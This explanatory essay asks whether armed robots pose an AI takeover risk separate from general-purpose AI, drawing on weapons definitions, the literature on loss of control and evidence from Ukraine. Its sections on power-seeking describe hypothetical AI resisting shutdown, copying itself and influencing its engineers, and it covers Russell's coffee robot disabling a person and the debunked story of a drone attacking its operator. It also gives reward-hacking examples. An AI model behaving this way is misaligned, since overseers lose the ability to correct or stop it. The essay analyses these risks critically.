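# Are Armed Robots a Separate Takeover Risk from General-Purpose AI?

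## What is being compared, and what counts as a takeover?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an artificial intelligence, or a small group of people using one, gains lasting control over a society against the will of its people. Many researchers who worry about takeover see the danger in software that can plan, persuade and break into computers without a body, rather than in the war against armed machines shown in films such as the Terminator series. Others argue that weapons able to pick their own targets pose separate dangers, or that an arsenal of them would make any takeover easier.

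Part of the disagreement is about words. An armed drone is a machine, and a general-purpose AI is software that can run it. Since the two can be parts of one system, it is hard to compare their dangers separately.

### Autonomous weapons

An armed robot is a physical machine that carries a weapon, such as a flying drone, ground vehicle or boat. The term applies whether or not a person is controlling it remotely. An autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it.

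International forums have no agreed version of that second definition, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which prepares briefings for the US Congress. The US Department of Defense has had its own since 2012, in an internal policy called Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 edition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), applies the term to any weapon that can choose and attack targets after someone has switched it on, "without further intervention by an operator". Weapons that an operator watches and can override also count, if they can attack without further input. The 2012 edition said "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2023 edition dropped the word "human", but that edition defines an operator as a person, so the meaning did not change.

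On an older page, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, describes weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". By March 2026 it was also using the American phrase "select and engage" (ICRC, 2026). *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (ICRC, 2025) describes what happens between activation and attack. Sensors register heat, movement, shape or a radar signal. The weapon compares the reading with a generalised "target profile", such as the outline and speed of a type of military vehicle, and strikes if they match. The person who switched the weapon on therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, or when.

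Nothing in that sequence requires AI, so the ICRC counts even a landmine as an autonomous weapon, though an unsophisticated one. It does not count a drone that only navigates by itself, or a computer program that advises an officer on targets. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) excludes mines from its scope, along with cyber systems and unarmed platforms.

Both definitions depend on what the human does. The Congressional Research Service points out that the American one does not depend on the weapon's technical sophistication. An autonomous weapon may therefore have very little intelligence, even though "autonomous" in ordinary speech suggests a will of one's own.

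The border is also blurred. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it attacks only those targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a case that is hard to classify. A brigade launches a drone swarm (many drones that coordinate with little or no human direction) at a formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The Pentagon's directive doesn't make clear whether the commander has still selected the targets if the drones then search the area for single tanks.

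### The body and the controller

An armed robot consists of a body, which is a machine that can apply force, and a controller, which is whoever or whatever determines what the body does.

The same quadcopter, carrying a camera and a small explosive charge, could be controlled by a soldier, a narrow AI system or a general-purpose AI. A soldier flies it remotely, watching the video and choosing when to dive. A narrow AI system is built for a single kind of task. One trained on images of armoured vehicles can scan the ground, find a match and steer the quadcopter into it. It may spot tanks better than any human but be useless for everything else. A general-purpose AI can do many kinds of intellectual work. The usual example is a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, acting as an agent, which means that it carries out chains of actions through other software. If told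 in plain English to keep supplies from crossing a bridge, it would have to work out what counts as supplies, and could then send flight commands itself or pass a target to the narrow system.

Some real drones already fall between the first two categories. According to Just Security, the Altius, made by the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and carry out a whole mission by itself. But Anduril's chief executive indicated in a 2023 interview that an operator must still make the final decision on each attack. The military could move the Altius from one category to the other by changing its instructions, and the aircraft would look the same to an observer on the ground.

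A general-purpose model commanding an Altius is hypothetical, but the Pentagon and at least one AI company have already fought over whether to allow such use. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the department took coercive measures against Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in February and March 2026. It did so after Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

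Some analysts want the controller to count as a weapon in its own right. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), places the lethal decision in the software that commands the drone. It proposes defining an autonomous weapon system as any agent, inside a munition or in the command software above it, that can select and engage targets without a human operator. The proposal was prompted by President Trump's order to the Pentagon on June 5, 2026 to update the directive within 90 days. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary what protections would accompany a revision that sped up fielding or curtailed human judgement. The essay *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, which presents the thinking of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, uses a narrower definition. It reserves the term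 for systems with both AI and physical armaments, and excludes cyberweapons and software that only assists human decisions.

CSIS's definition makes sense for military oversight, since a rule that covers only the drone misses the system that makes the decision. But it is awkward for comparing risks, because under it a language model directing a fleet of drones would itself count as an autonomous weapon, and the distinction between armed robots and general-purpose AI would disappear by definition. Naming the robot body and its controller separately avoids this problem.

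### Control, loss of control and takeover

Writers on AI often discuss losing control without explaining what control is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that being in control means being able to set goals that are attainable but not inevitable, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, which comes whatever anyone does, and someone who wins a fair lottery did not control the draw, because they could not win reliably.

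To have this ability, people must be able to choose and revise their goals. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. They also need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which Chin and colleagues call requisite variety, a term from the theory of feedback systems. Where one system contains others, the goals of the parts must fit those of the whole well enough.

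Suppose a fault makes a government's armed patrol drones ignore the order to return. The government has lost control of the drones, even though its officers can still see them and know what they want them to do. It may still control the border, and it very probably still controls the country. A claim about "loss of control" therefore needs to specify who has lost control and at what level, whether of the drones, the border or the country.

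People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. In a flash war, for example, fighting starts or escalates because automated systems react to each other faster than people can intervene. The governments on both sides would have lost the ability to keep the peace, but nobody would have taken over.

Other definitions are narrower, and some are too narrow for the present question. Somani and colleagues (2025), quoted by Chin and colleagues, describe human oversight that "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI". Under that definition, armed robots with narrow software could never cause a loss of control. Chin and colleagues are, if anything, too inclusive, since their examples of AI disrupting human control include an airline chatbot that issued discounts against company policy. The chatbot case differs from the end of self-government in severity and persistence,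 the two scales on which Stix and colleagues (2025), also in their survey, propose to place such events.

A workable definition is that people lose control when they can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system or a set of them. This may happen by accident or through slowly growing dependence. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, lists sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, and the gradual kind need not involve anyone seizing control at any point. A takeover is a loss of control in which another party gains lasting control over the society. That party may be an AI system or a group of people. In an AI-enabled coup, for example, a small group seizes the state, using AI systems in place of the human supporters it would otherwise need.

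The requirement that a takeover be lasting is the hardest to meet, because AI systems run on electricity and chips that people currently supply. This is why self-sufficiency matters, meaning the ability of AI systems to keep their power, chips and machines running without human labour. An AI without it would have to secure human cooperation by payment, deceit or force.

Mass killing can happen without a takeover. The Future of Life Institute essay estimates that small anti-personnel drones could cost $100 each in mass production. If half of them fail and delivery doubles the price, each death costs $400, and 100,000 deaths cost $40 million. These figures are guesses about near-future technology, and no data supports the 50% success rate. Even if they are right, killing 100,000 people would not by itself allow an attacker to govern the survivors. Chin counts a risk as catastrophic if it involves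 several million deaths or severe disruption to the global order, and an event could pass that threshold without anyone taking control.

### Why an AI might seek power

An AI system is misaligned if its goals differ from those its developers or users intended. Chin and colleagues use "goal" functionally, as when people say a corporation wants profit, so the word need not imply an inner life. A misaligned system might seek power, the argument goes, because money, computing power, influence and continued operation help with almost any goal. For example, a flaw in training might lead a sales agent to pursue high numbers on a dashboard instead of actual sales. The agent can't raise those numbers after a shutdown, so avoiding shutdown serves its goal. Extra copies on other servers would protect against the loss of the first. Engineers would try to correct the flaw, so influence over them would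 also be useful. None of these steps requires hatred of people or a wish to rule. Philosophers call this pattern instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same intermediate ones.

The argument depends on several conditions, each of which critics can dispute. The system has to plan well ahead, take into account that people can switch it off, and have a goal that more resources would keep advancing. It also has to judge its chances of success to be good enough. An agent whose only goal is to book a flight gains little from seizing a data centre. Whether training produces systems with durable, open-ended goals is an empirical question that reasoning about means and ends can't settle. Some researchers therefore propose watching for warning signs. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues (2026), in the survey by Chin and colleagues, offer seven indicators, including self-preservation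 and unauthorised acquisition of resources.

If the argument works, it applies to controllers rather than to the weapons they control. A program that matches camera images to tank silhouettes has no representation of its own shutdown, so the argument gives no reason to expect it to resist, however lethal the drone it steers. The argument would apply to a capable general-purpose model steering the same drone, and it would also apply to that model without the drone.

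### Three meanings of "distinct risk"

Someone who calls armed robots a distinct takeover risk may be making any of these claims:

- **Independent route.** Armed robots could cost people control without any general-purpose AI being involved.
- **Contributing factor.** Armed robots make a takeover by an AI or by a group of people more likely to succeed, though they could not bring one about alone.
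- **Safeguards of their own.** Armed robots call for rules or technical protections that efforts to make general-purpose AI safe would not supply.

Each claim needs different evidence. Supporting an independent route requires describing how machines running narrow software could get beyond human correction and stay there. It also requires specifying whether the claim is about loss of control or takeover, since a flash war could be a loss of control without being a takeover. Testing the contributing-factor claim means comparing the same AI, or the same plotters, with and without an automated arsenal to see how much the chance of success changes. This claim can be true even if a takeover is possible without robots. The case for separate safeguards depends on whether some hazard would remain if every general-purpose AI did exactly what its developers and users intended.

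People hold these claims in different combinations. The ICRC wants new binding rules on autonomous weapons because they endanger civilians and combatants, risk escalating conflicts and make it harder to comply with the laws of war. Those reasons would hold even if AI takeover were impossible. The Future of Life Institute essay also argues for separate governance, because the weapons could make mass killing cheap and nuclear war more likely, and because governing them would be useful practice for governing more advanced AI. These reasons are closer to global catastrophe, but they don't require the weapons to take over.

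One could believe that armed robots are only a contributing factor. On this view, the drones have no plans of their own but would give physical force to an AI that did, so once the AI is secured, the drones need no special treatment. One could also believe the reverse: two automated arsenals might draw their owners into a war that neither can stop, while a power-seeking general-purpose AI would get what it wanted through money, persuasion and hacking and have little use for either arsenal. Anyone who accepts an independent route has some reason to accept separate safeguards, because work on general-purpose AI cannot fix a failure that involves no such AI. They could still argue that ordinary military discipline and existing arms law are enough.

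## Where does the image of the robot army come from, and is it right?

### From Čapek to Skynet

The word "robot" and the robot uprising both come from *R.U.R.*, a play that the Czech writer Karel Čapek published in 1920. The title stands for Rossum's Universal Robots, a company that makes artificial workers out of a synthetic living substance. "Robot" comes from *robota*, a Czech word for forced labour. Customers buy the robots as cheap workers, and governments then arm them as soldiers. After one of the company's scientists makes some of them more like people, the robots revolt and kill every human but one. They then find that they can't make more robots, because the heroine has burned the formula. This means they aren't self-sufficient, a problem Čapek gets around in the last scene by having two robots fall in love.

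Čapek's robots each have a mind of their own, whereas in the *Terminator* films, which began in 1984, a central computer network called Skynet controls the machines and runs American defences. In *Terminator 2* (1991), the military hands Skynet its strategic weapons, and Skynet begins to learn very fast. When its alarmed operators try to switch it off, it launches nuclear missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home. Automated factories later build the metal skeletons seen on the posters to hunt the survivors.

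So software, rather than the robot army, wins the decisive battle in these films, using missiles that people had already built and connected to a network. Skynet is a general-purpose AI, since it plans, predicts how a foreign government will react and designs new machines. But the weapons also matter to the plot, because without them the operators might have succeeded in switching Skynet off. The films therefore illustrate armed machines as a contributing factor much better than as an independent route to takeover.

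### Robots without a takeover, or a takeover without robots

According to the entertainment site AIPT, Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, agreed in a discussion with the AI researcher Yann LeCun that the Terminator scenario is silly, but insisted that advanced AI is a serious matter because intelligence is power. The institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* sets out the reasoning, arguing that newspaper stories about killer robots combine three misconceptions: that the danger depends on machines becoming conscious, on their becoming evil, and on their being robots.

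An AI doesn't need to be conscious to do harm, since a driverless car that hits someone does the same damage whether or not it feels anything. It doesn't need malice either. People who build a hydroelectric dam don't hate the ants whose nest they flood; they have a different goal and more power than the ants. Tegmark used the same example in 2015 in Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*. The institute argues that a misaligned superhuman AI wouldn't need robots to cause trouble, only an internet connection, because it could make money, manipulate leaders and pay people to act for it.

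That last claim is weaker than it first appears, because it assumes an AI far more capable than any person, and because causing trouble falls far short of gaining lasting control. The institute also argues that humans control tigers by being smarter, not stronger, but they also needed hands to make and fire rifles. The comparison shows that intelligence can beat strength, but not that it can do so without the use of a body, whether its own or someone else's.

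The Future of Life Institute doesn't dismiss armed machines either. Its *AI FAQ* (2015) covers whether people could simply unplug an AI that turned on them. The answer starts with military systems, which designers would make hard to "unplug" because an enemy would try to do that. The FAQ treats badly specified goals as a separate concern.

Even people who stress intelligence sometimes use the robot image. In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), one speaker says that lions cannot understand how a rifle works, then urges listeners to think of superintelligence as "a new robot species".

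Pat Pataranutaporn, a technologist quoted in MIT Media Lab's *Will autonomous weapons make humans passive participants in war?*, has another complaint about the Terminator image. He thinks a friendly system that subtly manipulates people is more dangerous, because a Terminator is obviously hostile. He researches AI companions, and his remark is a judgement about which threat people would notice rather than a finding about weapons.

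*Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article, objects instead to the motive that the image gives robots. In it, Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argue that intelligence is the ability to use knowledge and skills to pursue a goal, and that it does not supply the goal. In their view, humans connect intelligence with dominance because they descend from social primates, among whom clever individuals gained status and left more offspring. Animals evolved a survival instinct, but AI systems did not evolve, so they have no such instinct unless someone builds it in.

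Zador and LeCun draw their evidence from other animals. Orangutans are highly intelligent but live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate in close groups without a clear hierarchy. They conclude that dominance-seeking is more closely linked to testosterone than to intelligence.

Zador and LeCun do not rule out the robot army, however. At worst, they write, armies of superintelligent robots might fight a third world war, but under human command. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, describes a takeover without robots.

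### Can a machine seek power without a drive to dominate?

The usual reply to Zador and LeCun accepts that machines have no instinct to survive and appeals to instrumental convergence instead.

In the Facebook discussion that followed the essay, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied with a toy decision problem. A robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off before it gets there, and the robot has a button that would disable the person. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point and the chance of being switched off is *p*. The robot can expect 1 − *p* points if it leaves the button alone and 1 point if it presses it, so pressing is better whenever *p* is above zero, even if it is only one in a million.

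The mathematics is correct, but it assumes that pressing the button has no downside for the robot. If pressing it carries an expected loss *c*, because other people may retaliate or the attempt may fail, the robot does better to press only when *p* is greater than *c*. Zador made essentially this objection. He argued that killing people is risky for any robot that is not all-powerful, and that people could build other robots to protect them. An all-powerful robot, he added, would have countless ways to stay switched on without killing anyone. That last point did not reassure Russell, because a machine that nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to prevent.

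LeCun accepted that the toy problem works but denied that engineers would build anything like it. He argued that the robot would have no reason to stay on once it had delivered the coffee. He also said designers would add safeguards to its objective, as carmakers add brakes, and would correct the objective if it caused unforeseen harm. Russell answered that companies already give powerful systems the wrong objectives, and pointed to social media software that maximised clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had noticed the problem and changed the objective.

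Both could cite the Facebook case because it supports half of each position. Competent engineers chose a harmful objective, but they were able to replace it because the software could not stop them. The case therefore provides no evidence about a system that could anticipate a correction and act against it, the situation that worries Russell.

The coffee example refutes the claim that a machine needs an evolved drive before it will disable a person. It does not show that training produces such single-minded systems. Russell also assumed the button, whereas a real system would have to find a way to stop people and get past any safeguards its designers had added. And disabling one person for the length of an errand is very different from holding power over a society. The orangutans show that an intelligent creature can lack a desire to dominate, which Russell never denied, but they are little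 evidence about software that optimises a goal someone else wrote down.

### The drone that did not kill its operator

In 2023 a story circulated that seemed to show a military version of Russell's coffee robot. At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London on May 23–24, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described training a drone in simulation to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites. The drone earned points for destroying them, but a human operator had the final say and sometimes refused permission. Hamilton said the drone therefore killed the operator. In his account, the trainers then taught it that it would lose points for killing the operator, so it instead destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

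None of this had happened, even in a simulation. On June 2 the society added a correction in which Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had never tested any weaponised AI in this way, real or simulated. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that the service had run such simulations. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) found no evidence of this one, though it notes that outsiders cannot check every simulation the Air Force may have run. The fact-checkers also could not establish where the thought experiment came from.

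Hamilton still maintained that the outcome was plausible and that nobody needed to run the experiment to see why. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, disagreed in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* (2023). He didn't think it could have happened as described, and he said the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons would have caught the problem. No experiment had been run, so both men were giving expert opinions about a hypothetical design.

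If the drone could not fire without permission, it could not have fired at the operator after being refused. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* therefore asked whether the imagined system could rewrite its own limits. It also asked why the trainers would only deduct points for attacking friendly forces when they could have blocked such attacks, for example by marking areas where the drone cannot fire. The scenario works only if the software treats the operator's refusal as one input among others and can still fire.

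The flaw in the scoring is realistic, though. Paul Scharre, who helped write Pentagon policy on autonomous systems, told DefenseScoop that programs trained by reward often do surprising things, usually by taking instructions literally or finding loopholes. His example was a program that played Tetris badly but learned to avoid losing by pausing the game just before the last brick fell. It did this without understanding the game's purpose or rebelling against its programmers. A simulated drone might find a similar trick by trial and error if the simulation included an operator it could hit and kept awarding points afterwards.

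Doing this on a real mission would be harder. A program that had not practised it would need to work out that the refusals came from a particular person, find that person and predict that the mission would continue without them. A narrow targeting program could not do that, but a capable general-purpose AI might, and it could apply the same reasoning to a human supervisor in an office. The mistake begins in the scoring and the software, although the missile makes it lethal. Even in Hamilton's version, people lose control of only one drone.

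The story took several days to spread. Sandboxx's *How a false story about the Air Force's 'rogue' AI* traces it to a long conference summary that the society published on May 26, with only three paragraphs on Hamilton. According to Fear of Landing's *Be Nice to Your Drone*, the passage had the heading "Is Skynet here already?" Few people noticed it until May 31, when social media users began posting screenshots, many without mentioning that the event was supposed to be a simulation. News outlets picked it up the next day. Channel 4 reported that Vice's article drew tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours. The correction came a day later and got far less attention. In *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation*, Tuquero (2023) rated as false a June 2 Instagram video that still presented the story as fact.

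The heading and the screenshots explain part of this. Experts also told DefenseScoop that the story arrived when the public was intensely anxious about generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Scharre thought it would have interested only a few specialists a year earlier. Shanahan believed it confirmed the worst fears of people who already distrusted the military's use of AI, so a retraction made little difference to them. These explanations are plausible, but nobody tested them. The source must have helped too, because a senior officer in charge of testing military AI had described the events as something "we" did.

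### What the public fears

Recent surveys give little sign that robots dominate people's worries about AI, although most of them include no question about robots. Films may therefore shape public opinion less strongly than this episode suggests.

Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans on June 22–28, 2026 how the "increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. 52% said they were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited, and 37% felt both equally. The concerned share was 37% in November 2021, when the wording was slightly different, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since 2023. This question doesn't measure what people are worried about. Pew also found that 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

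Job loss was also the most common fear in a much larger Anthropic survey of 51,993 Americans in late 2025. According to the news site Coinlive, 64% named job loss as a fear, 56% dependence on AI for thinking, and 52% misinformation. The exact figures warrant some caution because the survey came from an AI company and Coinlive's account is second-hand.

Question wording can limit which dangers appear in survey results. Research!America's *Please indicate which of the following statements comes closer to your view?* offered a choice between AI as an improvement to one's life and AI as a significant risk to its quality "through potential job loss, loss of privacy, or abuse of data". Respondents whose main fear was a robot army had no way to express it. In 2026, 48.7% chose the risk statement, up from 44.6% in 2025.

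When researchers ask about a wider range of dangers, people do raise concerns about control. *What's scaring people about AI?* (Travis M.) reports a study of 16 concerns in which misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest. Authoritarian control here means people using AI to hold power rather than machines taking it. But GZERO Media (2026) describes a poll by the research firm Public First in which loss of human control over advanced AI was among the most common concerns, and many respondents described scenarios where AI "takes control". This resembles the Terminator plot, but the phrase could also describe an AI hacking a power grid, with no robots involved.

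People do react strongly to armed machines when researchers ask about them directly. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) compared attitudes to different military uses of AI in nine countries and found that fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every one. But general fear of AI is not the same as opposition to arming it. People who saw AI as riskier tended to be more supportive of military AI overall, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. This may be because people who think AI is powerful also worry about rivals having it.

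None of these results shows whether people who fear an AI takeover picture robots, software or both. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) comes closer than most, because it asked participants to rate their concern about 12 risks on a five-point scale, with "autonomous weapons" and "general AI risks" as separate items. But people can worry about autonomous weapons without worrying that they will take over. A survey could measure directly how much of the fear depends on robots by asking half the respondents about robots taking control and the other half the same question about software. An older experiment varied its wording in a similar way. For GovAI's *Appendix C*, researchers randomly showed people the term AI, automation, machine learning or robotics, then asked which technologies used the one they had seen.

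## What can armed robots do today without people?

Both armies in Ukraine use armed robots every day, so the war there is the best source of evidence on what these machines can do. Most figures come from a government at war or from companies that sell drones, and outsiders can rarely check them.

### Drones that finish an attack alone

The pilot of an ordinary attack drone watches its video and steers it by radio until it hits something. Jamming can cut that link, and pilots often lose the signal just before impact. Engineers on both sides have responded by letting the drone finish the attack alone.

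Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал* includes an interview with Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now studies lessons learned for a Ukrainian drone regiment. He calls the usual method "target lock". A person finds a target in the video and marks it. The drone's software then keeps the target in view and corrects the course. If the link fails, the drone carries on towards whatever the person marked.

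VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes one such attack near the border village of Borysivka. A reconnaissance drone had spotted signs of a Russian drone crew moving into abandoned warehouses. Two pilots tried to hit the site with ordinary drones, but jamming brought both down. A third pilot then sent a Bumblebee, a small quadcopter with its own guidance software. His navigator confirmed the target by checking the picture against a digital map, and the pilot handed control to the software. The Bumblebee lost contact on the way down but kept the building in view and exploded against an outer wall. It is unclear whether the explosion hurt anyone. People found and chose the target and launched the drone, and the software steered the final dive.

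The maker claims in its documents that the Bumblebee had made more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025, and pilots told reporters that the number had since multiplied. But drones that people steer for the whole flight are still more numerous and cause most of the casualties, according to VTC News. According to Washington Monthly (2026), Ukraine made only a few thousand aerial drones in 2022. It now makes millions a year, but those totals don't separate the drones that can guide themselves from those that can't.

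Another Ukrainian drone, the Hornet, may also choose its targets. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence intelligence company Janes, told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of them towards a rough area more than 100 miles away, and that AI then directs them onto Russian military targets as they find them. Teslova (2026), who reports his account in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, adds that the developers trained the software on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment. If Brown is right, people choose the area and the kind of target but the drone chooses the individual target, which would make it an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition.

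Dnes.bg is more cautious. It reports that a Hornet operator stays connected through a Starlink satellite terminal on the drone, and that target lock takes over when a steep dive breaks the connection. It also reports that Ukraine is not fighting with fully automated weapons. The accounts may describe different ways of using the same aircraft, or "fully automated" may be a stricter standard than the Pentagon's definition.

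Experts who spoke to the Ukrainian news agency UNN expect operators to remain necessary. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, one warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone could develop an error on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman said image-matching software does not understand the situation as an operator does.

These drones create a small loss of control. Once the link is lost, the owner may be unable to call the drone back, even if a civilian car pulls up beside the target, because the feature that defeats enemy jamming also shuts out the owner's commands. The problem lasts for one flight at most, since the drone either destroys itself in a successful attack or runs out of power.

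### Ground robots

Ukraine's ground robots carried out 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to defence ministry figures in Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The figures in LB.ua's *Наземні роботи Сил оборони вперше виконали понад 30 тисяч місій за місяць* (2026) rise every month and total 171,253 from January to October. Units earn points for each successful mission and can spend them on equipment, which gives them a reason to log every trip.

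The ministry had contracted more than 22,000 ground robots by July, nearly twice as many as in all of 2025, according to *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026). Some of these robots may not have been delivered yet, and the same report mentions a continuing need for trained operators.

Most of Ukraine's ground robots are unarmed. They carry loads of 200 to 300 kilograms to the front and bring wounded soldiers back, because Russian drones have made the roads too dangerous for ordinary vehicles. Farr (2026) estimates in *Ground Robots Are a Logistics Revolution First and a Combat One Second* that logistics and evacuation make up about 19 of every 20 tasks in the units that use robots most. Farr, a blogger, draws on ministry data and on *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, a study by the Kyiv researcher Bidochko (2026). The Kyiv Independent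 also describes the vast majority of missions as simple logistics runs.

The best-known armed example is the Droid TW 12.7, a small vehicle with a heavy machine gun. In Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026), a Ukrainian army corps spokesperson says a single Droid defended a key intersection for 45 days in the summer of 2025, without Ukrainian losses. An operator controlled it from about 10 kilometres away.

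The robot also left the intersection regularly during the 45 days. The unit's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, said in *A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought off Russians* that it moved between positions when a command post asked for fire, and returned every two days to a crew sheltering about 4 kilometres from the line of contact. The crew spent roughly four hours servicing the gun, loading ammunition and charging the battery. UNITED24 Media describes a slightly different routine, in which the operator sent the robot out each morning for a day's duty. In both accounts, the robot let soldiers stay out of the line of fire but could not have kept operating for a week without them.

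Zinkevych now leads NC13, a unit that uses ground robots only for attacks. The unit claims to have carried out more than 60 assault and special operations, 103 sabotage missions and over 400 strikes in nine months. Some of its robots carry explosives and are destroyed with their targets, and bomber drones have dropped such robots. *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit* (Tucha, 2026) also reports the unit's claim to have saved 6,000 lives. Zinkevych explained that this is the number of people the robots replaced. For instance, the unit sends two robots to destroy a dugout, a task that might otherwise take up to eight soldiers. Some of those soldiers would have survived, so the figure does not measure deaths avoided.

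Robots have also attacked without infantry beside them. President Zelenskyy announced on April 13, 2026 that unmanned ground vehicles and drones had taken a Russian position by themselves and that its defenders had surrendered. Newsit's *Ουκρανία* (2026) reproduces his statement. *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), from the think tank RAND, points out that people operate the ground robots remotely, so the machines do not drastically reduce the number of personnel an army needs. RAND also considers them better suited to support tasks than to an infantry role.

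That November, Russian sources reported a larger assault near the town of Lyman by 28 armed ground robots, some with grenade launchers or anti-tank weapons and others packed with explosives. Defense Express' *Russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* treats the attack as unconfirmed. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, presents it as fact and concludes that Russian drones won. The Russian side had an obvious interest in publicising an attack it had beaten.

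Counts of Russian machines are no more reliable. Ukraine claims to have hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026. But *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) notes that the Ukrainian General Staff's tally since 2022 stood at 3,213 on November 23. The two counts can't measure the same thing, because the one covering nearly five years is lower than the one covering eleven months of the same period.

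Supply robots may matter more to takeover risk than armed ones, because any robot army would need supplies. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants robots to handle all front-line logistics. But they cover only the last stretch of the supply route, and people still load them, drive them remotely and repair them.

### Coordinated groups and swarms

Even the smallest drone can require up to six people to control and maintain unless it flies a pre-programmed route, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*. The main attraction of swarms is that they could let one person direct many drones.

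The simplest version of multi-drone control is already in use for cargo. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system in which an operator marks an area on a map. The software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding, and the drones take off one after another and fly to the area without GPS. The operator can switch between drones with a click and takes manual control for the last minutes of the flight. The ministry credits the system with helping one battalion double its deliveries within a month.

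Several companies have adapted this kind of coordination for attacks. Pasika, a system from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, lets small attack drones fly to a chosen area and circle there, communicating by radio, until they receive orders to strike targets the operator has identified. Swarmer, a Ukrainian-American company, put one scout drone and two bombers under a single operator, who uses the scout to find a target that the bombers then attack automatically. Swarmer also says it has run tests with up to 25 drones, but a test is very different from a battle in which the enemy jams radios and shoots at the swarm.

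Russia's V2U attack drones coordinate by sight, using the colour of each other's wings. A red drone might take the most important target and an orange one the next. If the orange drone sees the red one miss, it takes over the first target. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may attack out of turn, and the drones following it may do the same. This method lets the drones divide up a list of targets, but not plan a battle.

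Ukrainian officials describe swarms as unfinished. In The Standard's *Sci-fi or battlefield reality?*, the head of the defence ministry's AI centre, Danylo Tsvok, says they are "in the testing phase". Andrii Lebedenko, the deputy commander-in-chief, calls the existing projects small but growing. Swarmer's US chief executive, Alex Fink, claims that early versions of its technology have been in combat since April 2024, but he does not trust the software to decide what counts as a valid target. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the rival company The Fourth Law, calls swarms "totally overhyped", though his company wants full autonomy on a massive scale and he regards swarming as only one small feature of it.

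### Humanoid soldiers

Robots with arms and legs are much further from combat. In 2026 the American startup Foundation Future Industries sent two of its Phantom MK-1 humanoids to Ukraine. They took part in tests of non-combat logistics and reconnaissance, according to InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026).

Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, argues for humanoid robots on the grounds that people built stairs, ladders and basements for human bodies. Her argument appears in Zambian Observer's *Ukraine begins testing humanoid combat robots from the US*, which relays a CNBC report. But the MK-1, the humanoid tested in Ukraine, could lift only 20 kilograms, had a short battery life and wasn't waterproof. The tests also showed that it needed stronger joints and the ability to get up after a fall. Digi24's *Ucraina testează un robot care să fie trimis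 pe front* explains that humanoids often lose their balance and have about 20 motors, all of which must work.

Foundation claims its next model, the MK2, can carry 91 kilograms and learn some tasks from as few as 60 human demonstrations. The company plans early production in 2027, but in late October 2026 it ran short of cash and paid its staff late.

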